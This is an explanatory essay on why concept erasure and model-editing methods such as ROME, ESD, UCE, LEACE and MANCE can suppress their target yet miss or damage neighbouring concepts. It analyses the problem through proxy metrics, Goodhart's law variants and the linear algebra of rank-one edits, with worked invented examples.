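# Why concept erasure can succeed on its target and fail on neighbouring concepts

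## Concept erasure, neighbouring concepts, and the gap between goal and score

Concept erasure means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it no longer generates, contains knowledge of or represents a chosen concept. A concept here is a set of things, facts or styles that a person would group together, such as cars, virology or a particular painter's style. An engineer alters some of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output, hoping to remove the concept and leave everything else intact.

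To erase a concept, an engineer targets a word, a single fact, or a set of example texts or images, and this target is nearly always narrower than the concept itself. Nobody can list every sentence that asks for a picture of a car, so the engineer targets the word "car" or a modest number of sentences, then tests the edit on a similarly small set. The edit can pass that test even if the model still draws taxis and can no longer draw buses.

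### Three kinds of edit

Model editing changes one specific fact in a language model. A language model produces text by predicting how a passage continues, and facts show up in its predictions. Given "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, built a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) that alters the weights of one layer so that the model continues with "Paris" instead. They also tested it on false statements like this one, which would not have appeared in the model's training data, so a new answer almost certainly comes from the edit. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists practical uses: keeping a model current as the world changes (a singer releases a new album), removing sensitive information and correcting individual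 mistakes.

Erasing a concept from an image generator affects more than that concept. Text-to-image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step until they have a picture that fits the prompt. Because they are trained on images from all over the internet, they can produce pornography, and they can imitate a working artist when a user types the artist's name. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) give both worries as reasons for their method, ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), and mention a lawsuit against the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion. To erase a concept, ESD needs only a short text such as "Van Gogh". A frozen copy of the model predicts the noise with and without the text, and the edited copy learns to shift its own prediction in the opposite direction from the change the text makes.

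The alternatives to erasure had done poorly. The first public version of Stable Diffusion came with a filter against explicit images, but anyone with the code can switch it off. The developers trained version 2.0 on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 test prompts through it, and a nudity detector still found exposed body parts in 417 images, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

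Unlearning is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Most research on it has aimed to protect privacy by making a model behave as though certain records had never been in its training data. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) examines a newer goal, removing dual-use knowledge, which has both beneficial and harmful applications, in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. A developer might want a language model to lose the parts of virology that would help someone make a pathogen spread more easily, but still be able to explain to a nursing student how a vaccine works.

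The target is easier to specify in the privacy cases because the records to forget can be listed. Gandikota and colleagues point out that a visual concept may come from a large and unknown part of the training data, so nobody can give the algorithm a full list of what to remove. The same is true of a field of knowledge. The problems begin when a set of examples has to represent the concept instead.

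### Inside and outside neighbours

Suppose someone erases "car" from an image generator. Requests for "a red car", "a taxi" or "an automobile" should then fail too. These are inside neighbours, which are synonyms, subtypes or variants that belong to the concept. "Bus" and "truck" are outside neighbours, related concepts that the model should keep. The same edit can under-erase, leaving the model able to generate inside neighbours, and over-erase, making it worse at generating outside neighbours.

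Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, express the distinction as two sets of prompts. Their prompts combine 79 everyday objects with an optional size, colour and material, with three options for each attribute, which gives 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in all. For the target "car", the erase set holds the 64 prompts that contain the word, from plain "car" to "small red wooden car", and the preserve set holds the other 4,992. They measure how close a neighbour is to the target by the similarity of the two phrases in CLIP, a model that places texts and images in a common numerical space, and by the number of attributes one must add, drop or swap to get from one phrase to the other. The erase set does not cover the whole concept of a car, since it has no prompts for taxis.

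Whether a concept counts as part of the target depends on which target is chosen. "Bus" is part of "vehicle" but not "car", and "blue car" is part of "car" but not "red car".

How broad an edit should be also depends on its purpose. Someone correcting one fact wants a narrow edit that leaves the rest of the model's knowledge alone, while someone removing a hazard wants a broad edit and may accept some damage to related concepts. Gandikota and colleagues' method has a version for each purpose. One changes only the cross-attention weights, through which the prompt's text influences the image. It removes Van Gogh's style when the prompt names him and barely affects other painters' styles. The other version changes the remaining weights and also removes traces of Van Gogh from many other artists' styles. This interference is unwanted when the target is a named painter, but they want the broader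 effect for nudity, because a model can produce nudity from prompts that never mention it.

For facts, the boundary can be hard to draw even in principle. Following earlier work, Hase and colleagues call facts that should change along with the edit "in-scope" and the others "out-of-scope". If the Space Needle moves to Paris, a reworded question about its city is in scope, and so is a question about its country. The location of the Eiffel Tower is out of scope. It is less clear whether the Space Needle should still have opened for a world's fair in Seattle. Hase and colleagues give a sharper case, in which a reliable source states that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both something else, and philosophers have no agreed procedure for deciding which of these possible worlds is closest to the real one. A test of this edit would therefore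 have no correct answer for Obama's nationality. Anyone who builds a neighbour test has to stipulate whether some facts are in scope, and a different choice would give a different result for the same model.

### The goal and the score

Once someone has drawn the boundary, the aim of erasure fits in one line. Call the set of all inputs inside the concept I, and the set of everything else O. For an input x in I, let s(x) be the chance that the edited model's response no longer contains the concept. For an input y in O, let d(y) be the damage, meaning how much worse the edited model does than the original. The goal is then

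G = Σ p(x)·s(x) − λ·Σ w(y)·d(y)

where the first sum runs over I and the second over O. The weights p(x) and w(y), each set adding up to 1, express how much every input matters, for instance because people use it often or because a failure there would be grave. The number λ is an exchange rate between suppression and damage. A person correcting a single date would set it high, and a person removing instructions for a nerve agent would set it low.

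Nobody can compute G, since I and O are practically endless and s and d rest on human judgement of each output. What people compute is a proxy, a measurable quantity that they optimise or report in place of the real goal. They take a small forget set F, the examples that the method trains the model to suppress, and a small retain set R, the examples that it trains the model to leave unchanged, and let an automatic detector judge the outputs:

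M = (average of ŝ(x) over F) − μ·(average of d̂(y) over R)

The hats mark the detector's verdict rather than the truth, and μ is the relative weight implied by the training procedure or the report. The first term is the target score. If developers also test on fresh examples, F and R stand for the test sets, and the formula is otherwise the same.

Most publications report the two halves separately, under various names. Saha and colleagues use target accuracy, the share of erase-set prompts that still yield the concept (lower is better), and preserve accuracy, the share of preserve-set prompts that still yield what they ask for. In work on facts, "efficacy" is measured on the edited statement, "paraphrase" or "generalization" on rewordings of it, and "specificity" on other facts. In one of their tests, Meng and colleagues use 10,000 records, each with one statement, one paraphrase and one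 unrelated fact. Each record therefore has two sentences to test what the edit should change but only one to test what it should leave unchanged, and that one is not about a neighbouring fact. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still defines generalization by paraphrases of the original query and specificity by unrelated facts.

### Three sources of the gap

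The score can depart from the goal because of which examples the developer chose, because of what the detector registers, and because of how the formula weighs damage. On the suppression side the arithmetic separates neatly:

(average of ŝ over F) − Σ p·s = [average of ŝ over F − average of s over F] + [average of s over F − Σ p·s]

The first bracket is the detector's error on the examples it judged. The second is the difference between those examples and the concept as a whole, and it would remain even if a perfectly reliable human judged every output.

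The second bracket can be large even when the detector makes no mistakes. In a hypothetical case, a concept has 100 equally important phrasings, and the developer trains and tests on 10 of them. The edited model blocks all 10, but it blocks each of the other 90 only half of the time. The target score is 100%, while the true rate of suppression is (10 + 45) / 100, or 55%, so the gap is 45 percentage points.

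The small sample is only part of the reason. If the developer had drawn 10 new phrasings at random from the 100 and tried each once, this same model would have had about a one in 400 chance of blocking them all. The original ten failed to expose the problem because the edit had targeted those exact phrasings. A held-out neighbour test, which uses inside and outside neighbours that played no part in making or tuning the edit, is therefore much more informative than a longer list of training phrasings.

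Detectors can make erasure look less or more successful than it is. Researchers commonly measure nudity by counting the images in which a program detects exposed body parts. *VisualErase* (2026) reports that one such program, NudeNet, frequently flags censored or non-explicit pictures, which makes a successful edit look worse than it is. The paper uses an evaluator built on a vision-language model instead. To test whether Van Gogh's style returns after erasure, it checks whether that style is the top prediction of a 129-style classifier. An image could keep much of his brushwork and still count as erased if another style scored slightly higher.

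The score also depends on the detector's threshold. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) defines a nudity exposure rate as the share of images in which the detector finds an exposed body part with confidence above k, and reports results for k at 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. One erased model has a rate of 9.27% at 0.5. A higher k can only lower this rate, even though the images stay the same. The paper's own method keeps its reported advantage at all four thresholds, which supports the comparison more than the absolute rates. For language models, the detector is usually a comparison of probabilities. If "Paris" counts as correct whenever it is the most likely next word, a model that gives Paris 40% and Seattle 35% passes in full, with most of the old association still in place.

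Weighting is the least visible of the three sources. Suppose a generator can draw 1,000 things besides cars, and erasing "car" halves its success on five other vehicles but leaves the other 995 unchanged. The average damage is 0.25% if everything counts equally, but 25% for a user who cares as much about those five vehicles as about everything else combined. A plain average over a preserve set, such as the preserve accuracy of Saha and colleagues, gives forks and handbags the same weight as buses, which is why they also plot the results against distance from the target. A retain set containing only distant concepts is worse, because the score then excludes the damage to buses.

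### Goodhart's law and its variants

In a 1975 article on monetary management, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

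Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In their setting, a "regulator" wants a system to be in states where the goal has a high value. The regulator cannot observe the goal, so it admits only states in which a proxy exceeds some threshold. For erasure, the states are the possible edited versions of a model, and the regulator might admit only those that block at least 95% of the test prompts.

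The regressional variant arises whenever the proxy equals the goal plus random error, because the versions with the highest proxy values tend to have large errors in their favour. A laboratory that tries fifty settings of an erasure method and publishes the best result will overstate how well the method works. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also mild, because the version with the best score is still the best guess at which version works best. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the law should refer to something going unexpectedly wrong, not to irreducible error of this kind.

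Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation carries the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolation, and regressional Goodhart to interpolation. Erasure fits this description. An unedited model that cannot draw "a car" cannot draw "a red car" either, since both abilities come from the same training images, so a test on "car" alone would be an excellent proxy. Erasure puts the model in a state that ordinary training never produces, where it can still draw "a red car" despite failing on "a car".

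Causal Goodhart concerns interventions. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case in which the goal influences an intermediate variable, which in turn influences the measure. A regulator who sets the intermediate variable directly can raise the measure without affecting the goal. In an image generator, the ability to depict cars affects the responses to test prompts, which make up the score. An edit that changes only how the model reacts to the word "car" acts on an intermediate step between the ability and the score. Gandikota and colleagues show that Stable Diffusion has such a step. The cross-attention weights' contribution to a picture of a car depends on whether the prompt contains the word, while the self-attention weights contribute the features of a car either way.

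The adversarial variant requires a second agent with its own aims, who exploits the regulator's choice of measure. It would cover people who craft inputs to bring an erased concept back. Ordinary prompts involve no such agent, so the variant explains little about failures on neighbouring concepts. One could stretch it to cover an author who picks convenient test prompts to publish a good score, but that would be a criticism of the author rather than an explanation of those failures.

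Erasure therefore mainly involves the extremal and causal variants of Goodhart's law, plus the regressional variant whenever someone selects the best of many runs. It can be hard to tell which variant a particular failure belongs to. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models trained against a learned judge of quality, predicts that causal Goodhart will look much like regressional Goodhart in its measurements. A curve of score against goal shows that the two diverge, but finding out why requires examining the mechanism.

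### Weak and strong forms

How bad can the parting get? El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the simplest possible model,

M = G + ξ

in which the measure is the goal plus a discrepancy ξ. In the case of the 100 phrasings, counting suppression only, M is 1, G is 0.55 and ξ is 0.45. Over a range of candidates, G and ξ both vary. If they vary independently, and ε² is the variance of ξ divided by the variance of G, the correlation between measure and goal is 1/√(1 + ε²). A small discrepancy means a correlation near 1, and the measure looks trustworthy.

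Optimisation discards most candidates and keeps the top fraction α by measured score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask how the score correlates with the goal among these remaining candidates. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation falls to about zero, because raising the score further does not help the goal. In the strong version, the correlation turns negative and raising the score further harms the goal.

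Which form appears depends on how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. When the goal and the discrepancy both follow normal distributions, the correlation falls to zero, but very slowly. When the goal is bounded and the discrepancy follows an exponential distribution, the goal improves at first, then levels off however high the measure climbs. When the discrepancy follows a power law, with much more frequent extremes than the goal, the correlation among the top candidates turns negative. With an initial correlation of 0.99, the paper's rule of thumb for normal distributions allows selecting roughly the best one in fifty billion. Under heavy tails, the advice is to keep at least the top 14%. That limit rises to 49% if the initial correlation is 0.9, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

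These figures do not transfer directly to erasure. Rates of suppression and damage lie between 0 and 100%, so neither the score nor the goal can grow without limit, as they do in some of the theorems. The goal and the discrepancy are also not independent, because the same change of weights affects both. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence and find that the dependence can matter a great deal. In one of their examples, the goal falls towards its minimum as the measure grows, and falls faster when the discrepancy has lighter tails, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. They also identify a benign form, in which the correlation vanishes although the goal keeps rising to its maximum. (Their definitions of weak and strong refer to where the goal ends up, and differ somewhat from the earlier ones.) The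 basic distinction is still useful for erasure: under the weak form the score stops tracking the goal, and under the strong form the goal gets worse as the score improves.

### The objection that this is only poor generalisation

A sceptic may doubt that Goodhart's law adds anything to this explanation. Machine learning researchers have always called it poor generalisation when a model trained on ten phrasings does badly on the other ninety, and the remedy is more and better examples.

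El-Mhamdi and Hoang reply that overfitting is an instance of Goodhart's law. In supervised learning, the goal is accuracy over the whole population of cases, the measure is accuracy on the training sample, and optimising the measure can continue past the point where it helps the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant likewise count out-of-sample prediction as a form of the law's extremal variant. On this view, the sceptic and the Goodhart theorist are describing the same phenomenon. The sceptic is right that the older name, overfitting, is enough for these examples.

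The older name does not cover everything, however. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, distinguish between estimation error, which arises because training uses a finite sample instead of the full distribution, and misspecification, which is a fault in the objective itself. Taxis that survive erasure are an estimation error, and adding taxis to the forget set would help. A classifier that mistakes Van Gogh's brushwork for someone else's is a misspecification, and so is an average that gives buses very little weight. More training prompts would not fix either fault if the classifier and the weights stayed the same.

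Maier and colleagues also point out that far more functions agree with a finite sample than agree with the truth, so a good fit to the sample leaves the outcome underdetermined. In the example of 100 phrasings, if the model either blocks or answers each of the 90 untested ones, there are 2⁹⁰ possible patterns, about 10²⁷. All of them are compatible with a perfect target score, and exactly one is complete erasure. They are not equally likely, because neural networks tend to treat similar inputs alike, which favours patterns closer to complete erasure. But whether erasure extends to the untested phrasings then depends on that tendency, and the score provides no evidence about it.

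### Telling the weak form from the strong

The sceptic's vocabulary also leaves open whether a developer with disappointing held-out results should train longer, which is probably the best reason to keep Goodhart's. More training is wasted under the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong form.

Measuring one finished model is not enough to decide between them. That requires increasing the pressure in steps, saving the model at each step and testing every version on held-out neighbours. In ESD, the obvious settings to vary are the number of training steps (1,000 in the experiments of Gandikota and colleagues) and a factor η that multiplies the push away from the concept. In ROME, the number of edited layers can be varied. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* describes repeating the edit in up to six layers, at which point the scores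 began to show clear failures.

The invented figures below continue the example of the 100 phrasings. λ is 1, and the retain set is so far from the concept that the measured damage is zero in every row. The first row is an early version of an edited model, and each of the other rows is a possible result of training it further.

| Version | Ten tested phrasings blocked | Other 90 blocked | Whole concept blocked | True damage outside | Score | Goal |
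|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 40% | 42% | 2% | 60 | 40 |
| Later, score still tracks the goal | 100% | 90% | 91% | 4% | 100 | 87 |
| Later, weak Goodhart | 100% | 40% | 46% | 6% | 100 | 40 |
| Later, strong Goodhart | 100% | 50% | 55% | 30% | 100 | 25 |

The three later versions have the same score. In the weak case, the goal is unchanged and the gap between score and goal has widened from 20 points to 60. In the strong case, the model blocks more of the concept than before, but the goal has dropped by 15 points because the damage to outside neighbours has grown faster than the suppression.

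Maier and colleagues hold that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that for general-purpose AI systems under heavy optimisation the strong form is plausibly the default. The problem is more manageable in erasure, because a developer can test each saved version and go back to the best one. But the developer has to settle λ to decide which version is best. Someone removing a serious hazard might set λ to 0.2 instead of 1. The goal in the last row then rises from about 42 to 49, and the further training that ruined the model when judged with λ at 1 counts as an improvement.

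## Why a weight edit also changes what resembles its target

An erasure method changes numbers in a weight matrix that the model also uses to process every other input. For the simplest methods, one can calculate how much an edit affects another input, which depends on how much that input overlaps with the target inside the model. An inside neighbour such as "taxi" and an outside neighbour such as "bus" can overlap equally with "car".

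### A layer as a memory

A language model turns each token of text (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers update. Each layer includes a block of two matrices with a simple nonlinear step between them. Meng and colleagues edit the second matrix, W, which they treat as an associative memory, an idea from the 1970s. In this view, the vector k that reaches W is a key, and the product Wk is the value stored under that key. If the columns of K are the keys of ordinary text and the columns of V are their values, W is the matrix that minimizes the squared error between WK and V.

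A memory of this kind has no separate slot for each fact. Because multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, any edit that changes the output for k₁ and leaves the output for k₂ alone must also change the output for the mixed key 0.8k₁ + 0.6k₂, by 0.8 times as much.

ROME's key for a subject is the vector at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over about fifty short random passages that end with the name. In GPT, later text can't affect a token's vector, so "The Space Needle is located in" and "The Space Needle opened in" produce the same key and undergo the same change at this layer. The edit therefore preserves the opening date only if the new value does. ROME finds that value by gradient descent, adjusting a vector until the model answers "Paris" while penalizing changes to the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a".

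### The rank-one edit

Call the subject's key k∗ and the new value v∗. ROME needs a matrix W′ for which W′k∗ = v∗ and which otherwise fits the ordinary keys and values as well as possible. Let C = KKᵀ. This is the second-moment matrix of the ordinary keys, whose entry in row i and column j adds up the products of their ith and jth coordinates. Because W is the best fit to the ordinary pairs, it satisfies

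WC = VKᵀ

The requirement W′k∗ = v∗ adds one term to this condition, with an unknown vector Λ (a Lagrange multiplier):

W′C = VKᵀ + Λk∗ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λk∗ᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ. Substituting this into W′k∗ = v∗ determines Λ, and the edit is

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

The change is one column vector multiplied by one row vector, which is what "rank-one" means. For any other key k, the new output is

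W′k = Wk + s(k)·(v∗ − Wk∗), where s(k) = (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k∗ᵀC⁻¹k∗)

All outputs move along the line from Seattle to Paris, and s(k) is the share of the full change that k receives. (It is unrelated to the suppression rate s(x) of the previous section.) The share is 1 for k∗ and 0 for a key whose output the edit does not change. It can also exceed 1 or be negative, and a negative share means that the output moves in the opposite direction.

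Take keys with only two coordinates. The subject's key is (1, 0), a paraphrase has the key (0.8, 0.6), and an outside neighbour has the key (0.8, −0.6). Both overlap with the subject equally. Let C have 1s on its diagonal, and vary the off-diagonal entries:

| Off-diagonal entries of C | Share for the paraphrase | Share for the neighbour | Average squared share over ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
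| 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| −0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

For the second row, C⁻¹k∗ is proportional to (1, −0.5), so the share of a key (a, b) is a − 0.5b. This share is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 for the paraphrase and 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 for the neighbour, so the neighbour changes more than the subject does.

Positive off-diagonal entries mean that the two coordinates usually have the same sign in ordinary text, so the paraphrase lies in a common direction and the neighbour in a rare one. Since the edit minimises the total disturbance to ordinary text, it shifts the change towards rare directions. The last column shows that the average squared disturbance is a quarter lower than when the first coordinate alone is used as the share. However, the neighbour's share rises from 0.8 to 1.1. This is a small example of the weighting problem described in the previous section.

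Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text. The sample doesn't label keys as paraphrases or neighbours, so how the edit separates them depends on which text went into C, not on what the editor intended. Real keys have thousands of coordinates, which leaves more room to separate the two, but the formula uses that room to protect whatever is common in the sample.

Because the later layers are nonlinear, a share of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of the answer "Paris". Half of the change might be enough to flip an answer or might have no visible effect. The effect also depends on the size of the full change. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe ROME-style editors as fine-tuning in two steps, in which gradient descent finds v∗ and a least-squares formula then writes it into the matrix.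 They found that the gradient descent overshoots. GPT2-XL assigns an average probability of 39% to facts from its original training, but 98% to facts written in by a batched version of ROME. Stopping the descent as soon as the new answer is the most likely one reduces the 98% to 47%.

If stopping early shortens v∗ − Wk∗, neighbouring concepts should change less, because each receives a fixed share of that change. Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 successive edits to each of two Llama models with three editing methods. Early stopping improved the score on neighbouring subjects by 2.7 to 9.1 points in five of the six cases and lowered it by about one point in the sixth. The result agrees with the formula but supports it only weakly, because so much else changes over 10,000 edits.

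### Lists of concepts to keep

An image generator can be edited in a similar place, its cross-attention weights, which are linear matrices applied to the prompt's embedding (its vector form). TIME, an earlier method, edits these matrices while limiting change equally in every direction. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* that using TIME to make "doctor" produce women might also make "teacher" produce women. Their method, UCE, lets the editor list the concepts to preserve.

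For a set E of embeddings c to erase, each with a replacement output v, and a set P of embeddings to preserve, UCE chooses the new matrix W′ that minimises

Σ over E of ‖W′c − v‖² + Σ over P of ‖W′c − Wc‖²

To erase a painter's style, v might be the old output for "art"; for nudity, it is the old output for an empty prompt. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in one step:

W′ = (Σ over E of vcᵀ + Σ over P of Wccᵀ)(Σ over E of ccᵀ + Σ over P of ccᵀ)⁻¹

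The edit takes less than a minute and needs no training. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) still uses UCE as a baseline because the formula works for any model with linear cross-attention matrices of this kind.

The inverse exists only if the embeddings in E and P together span the whole space. Gandikota and colleagues ensure this by adding every coordinate direction to P. *Empty SPACE* (2026), which builds on the same formula, notes that such a term also helps preserve other concepts.

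When E contains a single embedding c∗, the solution has the same form as ROME's. Writing A for the sum of ccᵀ over P, any other embedding c receives the share

s(c) = (c∗ᵀA⁻¹c) / (1 + c∗ᵀA⁻¹c∗)

In UCE, the list of preserved concepts replaces ROME's Wikipedia sample. The denominator has an extra 1 because UCE only penalises error on the target, whereas ROME requires an exact match, so even the target receives slightly less than the full change.

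A two-dimensional example shows what such a list can do. Let "car" be (1, 0), "bus" (0.8, −0.6), "minibus" (0.6, −0.8) and "truck" (0.8, 0.6), with a weight of 0.1 on each coordinate direction. The goal is to erase "car" and keep the other three.

| Concept | Share with no list | Share with "bus" listed | Share with "bus" and "truck" listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| bus | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
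| minibus | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.25 |
| truck | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.34 |

Listing "bus" protects it well and also reduces the change to "minibus", which is unlisted but close to "bus". "Truck" lies on the other side of "car", and its share of the change rises from 0.73 to 1.15. If the editor then lists "truck" too, "bus" and "truck" are both moderately protected, but "car" receives less than half of the intended change. The embedding of "car" equals 0.625 times the sum of the embeddings of "bus" and "truck", so a linear layer that kept its outputs for those two exactly the same could not change its output for "car" at all.

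Embeddings in a real generator have hundreds of dimensions, so a few listed neighbours rarely determine the target's output like this. A long list can, because once the listed embeddings span the whole space, every further erasure is a compromise between the two sums. But a short list gives unlisted concepts less protection. When Gandikota and colleagues erased ten artists, they needed to list about 500 others before painters on neither list were almost unchanged.

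### Removing a direction

Other methods alter the vectors inside a model instead of assigning new outputs. If a concept corresponds to a direction u (a vector of length 1), one can subtract each vector's component along it:

x′ = x − (x·u)u

This is also a rank-one edit. Folding it into the next matrix gives W′ = W − (Wu)uᵀ, which is ROME's formula with u as the key, zero as the new value and the identity matrix as C.

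Suppose a second concept has its own unit direction d, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between d and u. The projection turns d into d − ρu, whose squared length is 1 − ρ², so the second concept loses a fraction ρ² of its squared signal. A concept with ρ = 0.6 loses 36%, one with ρ = 0.9 loses 81%, and one with ρ = 0.1 loses 1%. If the edit removes several perpendicular directions, the losses add, so a neighbour with cosines of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to three such directions would lose 61%.

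A classifier can stay accurate despite a weaker signal when there is little noise. For example, a concept that loses 36% of its squared signal keeps 80% of its amplitude. The same loss matters much more for a concept the model represents faintly.

INLP (iterative nullspace projection), a method from 2020, repeats this operation. It fits a linear classifier for the concept, projects out the direction that the classifier uses, then fits another. LEACE, from 2023, removes the difference between the average vectors of the two classes, for example biographies of men and of women, in one step. According to *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can then beat the accuracy of always guessing the more common class, and that no other projection of this type alters the vectors less.

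The guarantee holds for classifiers that one fits in the ordinary way, by minimising a convex loss such as that of logistic regression. When the class averages coincide, the best fit gives the vector no weight at all. Nonlinear classifiers are another matter. Suppose that members of class A have the value +1 or −1 equally often, and members of class B +3 or −3. Both averages are zero, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and logistic regression does no better than a coin toss. A classifier that squares the number sees 1 for class A and 9 for class B and is always right. (Even a single cut placed by hand at 2 would be right three times out of four, which is why the qualification about fitting matters.)

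Avitan and colleagues measured how much information remains in practice. They trained small nonlinear classifiers on vectors from 13 language models, first after applying LEACE and then after also projecting out the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. The concepts were sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a biography, and the safety of a response.

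| Concept | Guessing the commoner class | After LEACE | After also removing two variance directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% |

Unequal variance accounts for nearly all of the remaining information about sycophancy, about half for safety, and only about a quarter for gender. The rest must take a more complicated form.

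### Comparing methods at equal damage

To remove that remainder, Avitan and colleagues propose MANCE (manifold-aware concept erasure). They assume that the vectors a model produces for natural inputs occupy only a thin, curved part of the space, and that an edit does less collateral damage if it stays within that part. In each of 60 rounds, MANCE takes the direction that most affects a nonlinear classifier's prediction of the concept and keeps only the part that lies along the main directions in which nearby natural vectors vary. It then moves the vector by at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbours. A version called MANCE++ first applies LEACE and the variance projection.

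Their comparison with other methods measures both suppression and damage. After an edit, they train a new classifier, or probe, on the edited vectors, because the edit may work only against the classifiers that guided it. Leakage is the probe's accuracy on test examples minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They measure damage as the drop in accuracy on a control concept: the person's profession when the target is gender, a response's helpfulness when it is safety, and answer preference when it is sycophancy.

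Any method can reduce leakage by destroying more of the vector, so the methods are compared under a limit on damage, such as a loss of at most 1 percentage point on the control. The reported result for each method is the step with the least leakage within that limit. The limit replaces the exchange rate λ of the previous section. In some settings a method has no step within the limit. Its average omits those settings, so the average has to be read together with the number of settings it covers. There are 39 settings for language models, one for each pair of model and concept.

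| Method | Leakage, budget 1 point | Settings covered | Leakage, budget 3 points | Settings covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 38 | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 38 | 13.8 | 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 39 | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE | 5.3 | 35 | 2.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 33 | 0.0 | 37 |

Obliviator, published in 2025, is the strongest earlier nonlinear method, but the paper reports inconsistent results for it. In this comparison, it has a result within the budget in all 39 settings, while in another table it has one in only 13, with no leakage in any of them. MANCE++ performs much better than LEACE and INLP either way, but its lead over Obliviator is harder to judge.

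The selection procedure also inflates the iterative methods' results. Avitan and colleagues choose the best step using the same test examples on which they report the result, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. LEACE has only one step, so its result isn't inflated in this way. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 17 points, but it could explain some of the smaller differences.

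Gender shows the trade-off most clearly, because it correlates strongly with profession. With a budget of 1 point, MANCE++ brings the probe down to chance in 3 of the 13 models. With 5 points, it does so in 12. But if profession is still readable in those 12 models and professions differ in their share of women, anyone who recovers the profession can guess the gender better than chance, so the probe has probably missed something. The probe is a small network trained for 200 steps, and Avitan and colleagues describe their results as measurements under a fixed procedure, not as guarantees.

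Their experiments on images of faces test the effect of overlap more directly. They erase each of 40 attributes from the vectors of the image model CLIP, then measure damage to the five attributes most correlated with the target and the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated include wearing lipstick (a correlation of about 0.8) and heavy makeup. LEACE is the best method to examine because its edit doesn't depend on which controls are measured. Damage to the least correlated controls stays within 1 point for 39 of the 40 erased attributes, but damage to the most correlated controls does so for only 20. The ρ² rule would predict this pattern if correlated attributes also have similar directions. The damage is usually small, since raising the limit to 3 points raises these counts to 40 and 37. Each test set has only 300 images, so differences of around 1 point are close to the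 noise.

MANCE++ reduces leakage further, but the overlap still affects it. With a budget of 1 point, it has a usable result for 39 attributes on the least correlated controls and for 19 on the most correlated. With a budget of 3 points, the counts are 40 and 34.

It is less certain how much of the method's advantage comes from staying near natural vectors. In a variant without that constraint, leakage averages between 5.7 and 10 points, and only 20 of the 39 language-model settings have a result within the 1-point budget. But the variant also replaces the separate step limit for each vector with one global step size, so the comparison changes two things at once. All of these tests measure what a classifier can predict from vectors at one point inside a model, not what the model would go on to write or draw.

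### Where the linear picture stops

The share s(k) is exact for one edit to one matrix, as long as the keys that reach the matrix stay the same. It is less reliable after many edits. Gupta and colleagues found that after thousands of successive edits with MEMIT, a successor to ROME, the size of the edited matrices in Llama3-8B grew to more than ten times its original value. The edited layers then contribute much more to the model's output than before and can override information from other layers. This can damage the output even for inputs that overlap very little with any of the edited facts.

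Gradient fine-tuning, the approach of ESD and of most unlearning methods, departs further from the formulas. For a single linear layer and a single example, they still apply. Gradient descent on the squared error ends at

W′ = W + (v∗ − Wk∗)k∗ᵀ / (k∗ᵀk∗)

which is ROME's edit with the identity matrix as C, so another key receives a share that depends only on its overlap with k∗. A retain set adds terms that pull chosen outputs back towards their old values, much as UCE's list does.

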